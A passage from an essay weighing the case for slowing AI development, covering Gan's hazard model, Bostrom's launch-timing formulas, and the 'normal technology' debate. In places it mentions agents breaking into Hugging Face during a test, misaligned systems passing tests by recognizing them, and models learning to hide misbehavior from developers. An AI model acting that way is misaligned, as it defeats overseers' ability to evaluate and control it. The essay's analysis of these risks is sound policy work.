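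The two countries would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and several companies in several countries would then develop AI slowly and in the open. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about everything except the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work. Axios' *First look* also quotes his co-author Thomas Larsen, who wants the final stretch of development to take perhaps a decade instead of the single year it might otherwise take. Semafor describes the plan as a temporary pause. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers", and that people must avoid the risks to enjoy the abundance.

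The newsletter *Faster, Please!* dismisses the scenario on the ground that one of its key premises is absurd. It applies the courtroom principle that a jury may disregard everything a witness said if the witness lied about one important fact. That test is too strict for a recommendation, because a plan with one unrealistic part can have others worth adopting. The test is more reasonable for a premise that everything else depends on, such as the deal between America and China. Kokotajlo accepts that governments may not listen but thinks people should still recommend what would be good.

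In *How to pace the US frontier*, his group, the AI Futures Project, also suggests four measures that the United States could adopt alone.

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to spend all their computing power on serving customers with existing models.
- **Minimum shares of computing power.** For example, 70% would go to customers and 25% to safety research, which would leave 5% for more capable models.
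- **Older models for research.** Companies could use AI in their research only if it had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- **A cap on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might limit it to, say, 1% a month.

The rule on safety research would be hard to apply, because much research serves both safety and capabilities and a regulator would struggle to tell them apart. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety allowance to improve capabilities would then fund the work alone but share the benefit with every competitor. However, companies might keep their best methods out of the published experiments, and people would then learn less from the research about the most advanced systems.

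The group considers the cap on risk ideal if assessors can apply it well. It would reward a company for using a safer design or withdrawing a misbehaving model, whereas the other measures only reward going slowly. But 1% a month is an enormous risk. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight-hours. A month has about 730 hours, so the cap would permit roughly 14,000 times as much risk per hour, and the risk would be to humanity's future rather than one aircraft. The AI Futures Project says that even this limit might be hard to achieve.

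### When slowing down helps

All these proposals assume that extra time makes AI safer. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines that assumption with a mathematical model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan counts any irreversible loss of human control over AI as a catastrophe, whether or not everyone dies. *Hazard* is the rate at which a risk accrues over time. If the hazard over a period adds up to *H*, the probability of a catastrophe in that period is 1 − *e*⁻ᴴ, so a total of 1.386 gives a probability of 75%.

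The hazard at any moment is

(*h* + *kv*)*e*⁻ˢ.

Here *h* is the danger per month of operating the current model, which continues as long as the model is in use. Training a stronger model adds danger because nobody knows in advance what that model will be like. This added danger is *k* per unit of capability gained, and *v* is the speed at which capability grows. Safety knowledge, *s*, reduces both dangers. An increase of 0.69 in *s* halves the hazard.

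A slower company spreads the same gains over more months. The total danger from training new models doesn't change, because the company takes the same steps, but people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer. If *s* stays the same, slowing down makes a catastrophe more likely. Supporters of pacing have to show that the company learns enough in the extra months to outweigh the added exposure.

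Gan's example starts when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, a company needs another 18 months to reach AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and the risk over those months is 75%. The hazard rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month, so three quarters of the danger falls in roughly the last three months.

In the example, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the total hazard even if safety research achieves nothing. The company trains no new models during the pause, so the only danger comes from operating the current one. This adds about 0.00235 a month to the hazard, or 0.0282 over the year. Computing power doubles every six months, so after the pause the company has far more of it and gets through the dangerous later stages faster, which lowers the hazard by 0.201. The total hazard falls by about 0.173. This multiplies the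 chance of avoiding a catastrophe by *e*^0.173, or about 1.19, raising it from 25% to just under 30%.

This benefit comes from developing AI faster after the pause, which many people consider a reason to avoid pauses. Gan's result holds only if the danger of each advance doesn't grow more than proportionally with speed, but a company in a hurry may well make more mistakes. If the pause begins after month 12.8, the model that people have to live with for a year is already so dangerous that the pause raises the risk.

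A steady slowdown lacks even this benefit. In Gan's example, if safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares of computing power that delay the final milestone by a year raise the probability of a catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that keeps the newest models out of AI research, so that companies must use models that are 21 months old, raises it by 16.8 points. The increase is larger because the rule slows the company most near the end, when the models are most dangerous. Amodei's wait of two or three months would presumably have a much smaller effect, whether it raised or lowered the risk.

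### When safety research makes progress

A pause can reduce the risk if researchers learn something during it. Gan considers a 12-month pause at the start, after which development continues as it would have, without the extra computing power. In his main case, each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. A year of research therefore multiplies that hazard by 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511. The probability of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%.

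However, Gan took the 40% as a starting point. The AI Futures Project had offered 75% and 40% "for the sake of example" when it explained its cap on risk, and Gan worked out that safety research would have to be 8.3% productive a month to produce those numbers. The model therefore isn't evidence that a year's delay would nearly halve the risk, but it does show how the result depends on the productivity of safety research, which is unknown. The same formula gives the following results for other monthly rates, if the risk at full speed stays at 75%.

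| Later hazard removed by each month of safety research | Probability of catastrophe after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| 0.9% | 72% |
| 4.2% | 57% |
| 8.3% | 40% |
| 15.8% | 17% |

A year of research would be extremely valuable if it were very productive, but hardly worthwhile if it barely worked. Amodei's phrase "greatly reduce the risk" implies a value toward the bottom of the table. The starting probability matters less for his argument. If it were 10–25%, the range he has given for a civilizational catastrophe, the pause in Gan's main case would reduce it to 4–10%.

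Other inputs are assumptions too.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time from automated software engineering to the final milestone at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped | 12 months | AI Futures Project's estimate |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Gan's choice |
| Source of the hazard at full speed | Half from operating models, half from training stronger ones | Gan's choice |
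| Share of the hazard in the upper half of the capability range | Three quarters | Gan's choice |
| Danger after the final milestone | None | Gan's choice, following the AI Futures Project |

The last row favors a company that gets through the period quickly. If a superintelligence stayed dangerous for years, safety knowledge gained before it arrived would keep protecting people, so delay would be more valuable.

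### Early or late

The AI Futures Project and Gan disagree about when to slow down. The AI Futures Project most wants to slow the late stages, because haste is most dangerous then and smarter AI systems could help with the safety research. In Gan's main case, slowing down earlier is better, because what researchers learn at the start protects people from then on, and the model people live with during the wait is still fairly harmless. The value of an extra month of waiting falls steadily and turns negative after month 15.9.

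They disagree because nobody knows whether stronger models make safety research much more productive, or how much of what researchers learn from weak models still applies to strong ones. Gan tests both, using a pause in which the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, but half of what researchers learn loses its value along the way, the best time to start a year's pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. Even then, the later start reduces the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate start. In this example, a company would lose little by pausing too early but could lose a great deal by waiting too long.

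MIRI's objection to pacing fits the same framework. If almost nothing people learn from present models applies to a superintelligence, extra time spent on them does not change *s*, and the first row of the table is the relevant one. Amodei's comparison with bacteria matters so much because his case requires current models to resemble a superintelligence closely enough for the lessons to still apply to it.

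### What a regulator could promise

Supporters of pacing want to keep the danger low without letting a rival catch up. Gan asks when a regulator could guarantee both. He uses a cap of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, close to the AI Futures Project's figure, and allows a delay of at most 12 months.

Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from operating the final model would be about 57 times what the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. In the main case, this would take at least 17.2 months, at 2.9 months per halving, even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety. The company has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 of delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, that would not be enough time, and no rule could satisfy both the cap and the limit on delay.

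Gan also finds a plan that works if research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. The company spends the first year only on safety research. It then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken, which now needs only an eighth of its computing power, and uses the rest of that power for safety. At 69% productivity, the risk of a catastrophe is 8%.

Customers get nothing for 30 months. Over five years, the loss is only 13% of the value of the company's services, because the later years are worth so much more, but few companies could survive 30 months without revenue. If a regulator knew that research was at least as productive as in the main case, it could require only 7.5 months of learning. The five-year loss would then fall to 4.1%, though customers would still lose about half the value of the first two years.

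A monthly cap also gives less protection than it seems to. If the three companies stayed at the cap for all 30 months, the total risk would be about 77%, higher than the 75% at full speed. Gan's plan does much better only because the hazard stays far below the cap most of the time. Capping the total risk over the whole period would avoid this problem.

### How productive safety research is

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Amodei claims that current models have made this research far more productive. Gan sees that as a reason for optimism, but not as a source of numbers a regulator could rely on.

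The closest thing to a measurement is the hundredfold reduction in attacks on infrastructure in OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face incident. That is more than the 57-fold reduction Gan's example requires, but it describes one kind of misbehavior, which OpenAI's staff already knew about, in models that already existed. It doesn't measure the reduction that matters, which is in unidentified dangers from a model that hasn't been built yet.

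Christiano's observation that penalties can lead models to cheat more cleverly is another reason not to read too much into such figures. Developers then see less misbehavior, even though the hazard may not have decreased. A company that judged its research by visible misbehavior could conclude that the extra time was working well when it had mainly taught its models to avoid detection.

A better test would measure how well safety methods carry over to newer models. Researchers could develop a method on one generation of models and apply it unchanged to the next two. An independent team would then look for kinds of misbehavior that it had not disclosed to the researchers. If the method worked almost as well on the newer models, that would support Amodei's belief that a year or two could achieve a great deal. If it worked much less well with each generation, a short delay would achieve little,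 and the case for a much longer one would be stronger.

A slowdown would provide time for such an experiment, and the embedded evaluators could serve as the independent team. The experiment could also make Anthropic's promise to stop more concrete, if the company announced beforehand which result would make it stop.

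## The view that waiting costs more lives than it saves

Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people could die because superintelligence was delayed. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive is on course to die within decades.

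Bostrom thinks building a superintelligence is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison other writers have made. A roulette player can stay healthy by putting the gun down, but a patient with advanced heart disease who refuses the operation soon dies. Whether and when to operate depends on the risk of the surgery, how long and how well the patient would live afterwards, and whether a better surgeon is likely to turn up.

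Bostrom still believes in the extinction scenario, and his calculations include risks as high as 99%. Unlike in most of his earlier work, he takes a *person-affecting view*, in which only the effects on people who already exist matter. In an *impersonal view*, the effects on all lives matter, including those of people who may never be born. He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, infinite ethics and the moral status of digital minds.

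### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. He assumes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If one were launched, medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying at about 0.07% a year, the rate for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would still die in accidents, but they would live another 1,400 years on average.

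Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If the launch added only 20 years, to make 60, the limit would be about 33%.

The general formula uses the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₀, and after a successful one, *m*₁, along with weights for the quality of life before and after, *q*₀ and *q*₁. Launching is better if

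*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

Doubling the quality of life after the launch raises the first limit only from 97.1% to 98.6%, but raises the second from 33% to 67%. Even 33% is above the 10–25% chance of a civilizational catastrophe that Amodei has given.

The formula is based on the assumption that a successful launch would give these extra years to the people now alive. In an online discussion of the paper, some readers called the 1,400 years arbitrary, and one doubted that everyone would receive the treatment. If success brings only a 10% chance that everyone gets 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves them with 40, the limit falls to 77%. With a 1% chance, it falls to 25%.

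Other readers asked why superintelligence should be the only way to defeat ageing. If ordinary medicine had an even chance of doing so in time, people could expect an average of 720 years of life without superintelligence, and the limit would be about 49%. Bostrom agrees that an anti-ageing breakthrough would justify a longer wait but notes that progress has been slow. Some readers also feared outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the machine. The formula leaves these out. Including them would lower the limit, but nobody can calculate by how much.

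The limit also depends on how much people care about the distant future. In the 97% figure, a year of life in the 3400s counts as much as next year. Bostrom tests a *discount rate*, which gives later years less weight. With a death rate *m* and a discount rate *ρ*, a person's remaining life is worth 1/(*m* + *ρ*) years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth 32.6 and 40 years are worth 18.2, so the limit drops to 44%.

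Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, so Bostrom also assumes that each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before. He gives the first two limits in this table, and the others follow from his formulas.

| Assumption about life after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% |
| 60 years | 33% |
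| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 44% |
| 60 years, discounted at 3% | 15% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good as life now, discounted at 3% | 72% |
| The same, with each extra year worth somewhat less | 61% |

On the person-affecting view, a 10% risk is therefore acceptable under all these assumptions if the only alternative is never to build the machine. A 95% risk is acceptable only to someone who barely discounts the future.

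### How long to wait

Most people who want a delay don't want it to last for ever, so Bostrom's second model asks when to launch. It assumes that safety research reduces the risk steadily. If the risk today is *p*₀, the risk at time *t* is *P* = *p*₀*e*⁻ʳᵗ, where *r* measures the speed of progress. A person's expected remaining years are

*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *P*)/*m*₁.

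The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Differentiating shows that waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as

*rP* + *m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *P*).

Here *rP* is the yearly fall in the risk. The right-hand side is the yearly loss of people who would have survived the launch but die before it. *m*₁ is a small credit for the time people live while they wait. With *m*₀ at 2.5% and a risk of 20%, the right-hand side is 2.0%. Subtracting the 0.07% for *m*₁ leaves 1.93%, so the risk has to fall by about 1.9 percentage points a year to make waiting worthwhile.

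| Risk if launched today | Yearly fall needed to justify waiting, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 2.2 |
| 20% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 0.4 |
| 95% | 0.05 |

Setting the two sides equal gives the formula in Bostrom's Appendix A for the best time to launch,

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the number inside the brackets is 1 or less, people should not wait. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year. The best wait is then eight months, and it adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If the risk instead halves each year, the best wait is 2.6 years, and it adds about 150 years.

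| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% | Risk at launch after that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | Unchanged |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 0.5% |

Very slow and very fast progress on safety both favor an early launch. If research removes 1% of the risk a year, the deaths during a delay outweigh the gain in safety. If it removes 99% a year, nearly all of the risk is gone within months, and waiting longer adds little. Rates in between favor the longest waits, because each year still removes a useful share of the risk but the work takes many years.

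The waits in the online edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* agree with this formula except in one case. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's table lists a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4. The discrepancy matters because that risk and rate of decline are close to MIRI's view. With a 3% discount rate, the best wait in the same case rises to 93 years, or to 44 if life after the launch would be twice as good.

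Bostrom's model doesn't fully support his claim that the case for building superintelligence reasonably soon survives even highly pessimistic assumptions. Someone who shares MIRI's pessimism and discounts the future at an ordinary rate could use the model to defend a halt lasting most of a century.

Discounting has a milder effect at lower risks. At a 20% risk, it reduces the yearly fall needed from 1.9 points to 1.3. It can also favor an earlier launch, because if life after the launch would be far better than life now, an impatient person wants it to begin sooner.

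### The death rate in the model

Bostrom's timing formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, so an average of 40 years left to live implies a death rate of 2.5%. Among 8 billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual 62 million. Most deaths happen in old age and most people are not old, so people can have an average of 40 years left even though today's death rate is only about 0.8%.

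With the actual death rate, a 20% risk needs to fall by only about 0.55 percentage points a year to justify waiting. If the risk falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best wait is about 11 years instead of eight months. The best wait would be somewhat shorter if the calculation included the aging of people now alive.

This correction brings Bostrom's position much closer to Amodei's. A one-year slowdown would raise the life expectancy of people now alive if it cut a 20% risk to about 19.4%. Amodei hopes a year or two of extra research would reduce the risk by far more than that. Bostrom's argument is therefore a weak objection to a short slowdown that meaningfully reduces the risk. It is a stronger objection to a halt of several decades, unless the risk is very high.

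### Moving quickly, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a superintelligence exists, because researchers can then probe the system itself under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the research. Before then, they can study only its weaker predecessors. He expects a "safety windfall" lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then a slowdown as researchers run out of easy problems.

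His first formula shows why a pause should end when progress slows. While the risk is falling by 25% a year, people should wait until it is below about 8%. Once it is falling by only 5% a year, they should launch if it is below about 32%. A 20% risk would therefore justify waiting at the faster rate but not at the slower one.

In most of Bostrom's scenarios, once companies can build the system, the best pause before they use it widely lasts from a few months to a few years. In many of them, it would also help to reach that point sooner, because a month of research then is worth more than a month now. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that companies should move quickly to that point and then be ready to stop briefly.

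He also models the value of testing. A system starts with one of seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, so the average is 50%. It fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. If the first test came before any further safety work, a single pass would cut the average to about 20%. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing, which does better than any fixed launch date. But the model assumes that the most dangerous systems nearly always fail. A misaligned system that recognized the tests could pass them all, and the developers would launch it sooner because of the results.

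A larger problem is that Bostrom's models leave out the chance that a misaligned system kills everyone before its launch, while researchers are still studying it. He does consider that AI could make the world more dangerous before then in other ways, such as through new bioweapons or a major war, and he finds that a doubled death rate would modestly shorten the best pause. In Gan's model, training and operating a system also add to the hazard. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release. If a superintelligence could escape in the same way, the months that researchers spent studying it would be among the most dangerous, and it would be a mistake to hurry toward them. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, but he expects his reasoning to apply to a gradual launch too.

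The timing would also be hard to get right. In issue 445 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that critics might compare pausing only at the very end to catching a falling knife. He notes that this plan is inherently risky, because anyone who reacts too late will have missed their chance.

### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

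- If it comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help.
- Work may move to less careful companies or less cooperative countries.
- An exemption for national security could shift AI from civilian to military use.
- Chips and methods may keep improving during the pause, so that progress afterwards is explosive.
- Enforcement may require a control apparatus that pushes the world toward totalitarianism.
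- A pause that governments present as brief may turn into a permanent ban.

He gives no probabilities for these, so the list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. One reader thought most of the items were straw men and that a pause in 2026, unlike one in 2023, would hardly be too early.

Bostrom prefers some kinds of pause to others. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. At the time of writing, he estimated any such lead at a few months. He considers a government moratorium riskier, and thinks an international ban is the most likely to become permanent. But he allows that if America and China were equally advanced in AI, both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centers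 were idle.

### Who bears the risk

A delay that benefits the average person can still harm some individuals. By Bostrom's formula, at a 20% risk, someone with ten years left to live should favor waiting only if the risk falls by about 7.9 percentage points a year, while someone with sixty years left needs a fall of only 1.3 points. People who are poor, ill or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain from an earlier launch, so Bostrom concludes that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favor one.

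He considers the reply that a person who has reached seventy has already had a full life. He thinks this belief reflects the illness and loneliness that now often come with old age, which a superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients over eighty, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

Many old people would still not want to gamble with their grandchildren's lives. Bostrom answers that young people also love their parents and grandparents, so concern for relatives roughly cancels out. But a grandmother may prefer a late launch for her grandson's sake even if she would die before it, and he may agree with her. Whether the concerns of old and young cancel depends on how strongly people hold them, which Bostrom has not measured.

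In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He suggests asking ordinary people what risk of being killed in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He expects them to reject risks of 95%, 20% and even 1%. His prediction is plausible but untested, and people might answer differently if reminded that they will otherwise die of something else.

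Häggström's most important objection is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. A heart patient chooses the surgery, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would choose for everyone. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

In the online discussion, Bostrom wrote that the outcome will probably be decided by processes that are not "morally optimal or maximally legitimate". He thinks it may be more useful to ask how people with some influence should try to nudge the outcome. This may be realistic, but it doesn't answer the objection. A company can't decide for itself that the risk is worth taking merely because nobody has set up a fair way to ask the people who would bear it. Delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it, including those who will die before a cure arrives,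 but the company did not create the causes of their deaths.

### Whether the paper is a recommendation

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. In a note at the start of the online edition, he adds that deciding which timeline is best "all things considered" would require weighing other important factors. He had planned to cover the impersonal view too, but set it aside to keep the paper from getting even longer.

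Häggström calls this a "deniability clause". He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. If critics attack the case for haste, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström holds him responsible for choosing to publish that half of the analysis first, and worries that it will encourage Amodei to race ahead. By September 2026, Amodei was calling for slower development.

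Bostrom accepts that people may quote the paper carelessly. He said in the discussion that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as the view he would endorse overall. But he thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers make progress on complicated questions by studying one part at a time. That approach is reasonable, but it would be wrong to cite his 97% as the risk he thinks humanity ought to accept.

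Participants then debated whether anyone actually holds the person-affecting view. Bostrom argued that governments do far more for their present citizens than for future generations, whom they often leave in debt. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity ends. Defenders of the view pointed out that it isn't selfish, since it gives weight to everyone now alive.

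In a footnote, Bostrom treats a given chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of the same share of humanity. One reader used this to devise a good test of what people care about. Suppose a launch would definitely kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. The average is 42 years, more than the 40 people would have left without the launch, so by the formula it is worth doing. The reader expected people to find this morally reprehensible.

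If the survivors were chosen at random, each person would have the same prospects under this deal as in a launch with a 97% risk of extinction. Someone who still thinks the launch is worse, because it could leave nobody alive, cares about humanity's survival as well as how many years living people get. That concern is a reason to wait that Bostrom's models leave out.

### Counting future generations

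More than twenty years earlier, Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had calculated the loss from delaying space settlement if people who might one day exist also count. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars, and assumed that each could support 10 billion people. Every second of delay in settling it would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

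Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, even though this looks like an overwhelming argument for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what the future could hold, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom wrote that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, that reduction is worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years.

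On the person-affecting view, by contrast, lowering the risk from 20% to 19% justifies a delay of about six months by his 2026 formula, or a little under two years with the actual death rate. This choice between moral views changes the answer more than any plausible disagreement about the speed of safety research would.

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people must weigh the risk that those people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe. His 2026 paper puts numbers on that tradeoff, so it is less of a reversal than some readers thought.

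The impersonal view doesn't imply waiting for ever either, since something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional increase in the chance of success equals the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best wait is 29 years, compared with eight months on the person-affecting view.

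Person-affecting and impersonal views apply the same reasoning to waiting but count different deaths during the delay. Someone with a person-affecting view counts the deaths of individuals, which happen constantly, while someone with an impersonal view is mainly concerned with the possible extinction of humanity, a rare event. The case for waiting would be weaker if sentient machines that replaced humanity had lives of comparable value.

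Most people probably hold neither view in its pure form, and even a fairly small concern for future people can turn a short pause into a long one. One reader proposed a compromise in which people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. Applied to the same example, Bostrom's formula then gives a wait of nearly 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to about 6.4%.

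"The A.I. Dilemma", a 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones, weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarizes it, a planner who wants the greatest total well-being must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, people who are already comfortable gain little from more wealth, so the planner should not risk their lives for much longer. If the AI also lowers death rates, the planner can accept a far larger total risk of extinction.

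Jones's result suggests that economic growth alone is a weak reason to build a superintelligence soon, and that medicine is a much better one. So it matters how much of the medicine would require a superintelligence. Some supporters of a halt would exempt cancer research, hoping that narrower systems could deliver most of the cures. If they are right, people could wait for a safer superintelligence and still save most of the lives that Bostrom wants to save.

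## The view that the scenario is a poor reason for restraint

Bostrom, Amodei and the researchers at MIRI disagree about timing, but they all think a superintelligence could kill everyone and that companies should plan for that possibility. Many other people who study AI think the possibility should have little influence on what a company does. Their reasons differ, and several would still want companies to hold back some dangerous models.

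Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor have developed this view most fully, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. The essay describes AI as a tool that people can stay in control of without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he was glad that people were researching existential threats. But he expects AI's effects on the world, good and bad, to take decades, because he sees many bottlenecks between a more capable AI and those effects.

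### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods, such as language models, from developing products and from people adopting those products. Methods can improve quickly, but products and adoption take longer, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

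One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testing misses. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting that a doctor had spotted the infection.

Learning through practice in the real world is also slow. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could expand road testing only as far as was safe at each stage. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it, nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station.

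*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and that hospitals are among the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says they mostly did so without going through their institutions. Another study found that the share of lawyers using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated figures of this kind. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

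The group's other reply matters more for the extinction scenario. Its forecast requires early adoption only by the AI companies, the government and the military. A company can use its newest model for research on the day it finishes training, however long hospitals take to adopt it. Slow adoption therefore protects people only if the danger comes from the way society uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor do think that benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment, so they consider the speed of progress in methods "not directly relevant".

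### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent, partly because no single scale measures intelligence across species. They prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but their tools enable them to alter the planet's climate.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, humans could lose control of AI in two stages. More capable systems would first acquire more power and then use it against people's interests. The two authors accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep such a system from gaining power, so they concentrate on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in alignment and would try to prevent AI from gaining dangerous power.

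They also doubt that AI will outperform people at many real-world tasks by as much as it does at chess. They predict that it won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can do at either task, and that people are already close to that limit. They think a fair test of persuasion would have to ask people to make a real sacrifice, so they give little weight to an experiment in which an AI persuaded people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate anyway.

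The AI Futures Project answers with a spoof paper that uses the same reasoning to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. Like intelligence, size has no single scale, since a snake can be 40 feet long but six inches wide. A jumbo jet is still obviously larger than a person. There may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. The group also sees no reason why the best forecasters today should be at the limit of what is possible. An observer in 1980 might have placed that limit at the level of professional pundits, but researchers later found amateurs who did better.

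One reader who agreed with the group's conclusion objected that these examples show small gains, like those each generation of runners makes over the last, rather than runaway growth. That criticism is fair, but the danger doesn't depend entirely on runaway growth. The group points out that machines only as capable as the brightest humans could still work many times faster than people, and that companies could make as many copies of them as they liked.

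### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI with methods that engineers already use. Auditors can check a system before and after release, and monitoring software can alert staff when it behaves unexpectedly. Engineers can also limit the system's access to what its task requires and add cut-offs that stop it automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor have less confidence in training a model to refuse harmful requests, because harm depends on context that the model may lack. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email doesn't have the information to determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud.

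They apply the same reasoning to an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips. If a robot told to quickly fetch some paperclips tried to steal them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system that took instructions this literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They acknowledge the harder case of an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. They call deception an engineering problem in which developers have an advantage, because they can examine the system's internals and use other AI systems to catch it.

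The AI Futures Project accepts that control is valuable in the early stages, when systems are roughly as capable as people. For later stages, it borrows a joke that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Intelligence agencies know this, so as well as securing their computers, they try to make sure their own staff are loyal, which is the equivalent of alignment.

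Ordinary security is cheaper and more reliable than an attempt to perfect a model's motives, but only while people can still outwit the model.

### Resilience

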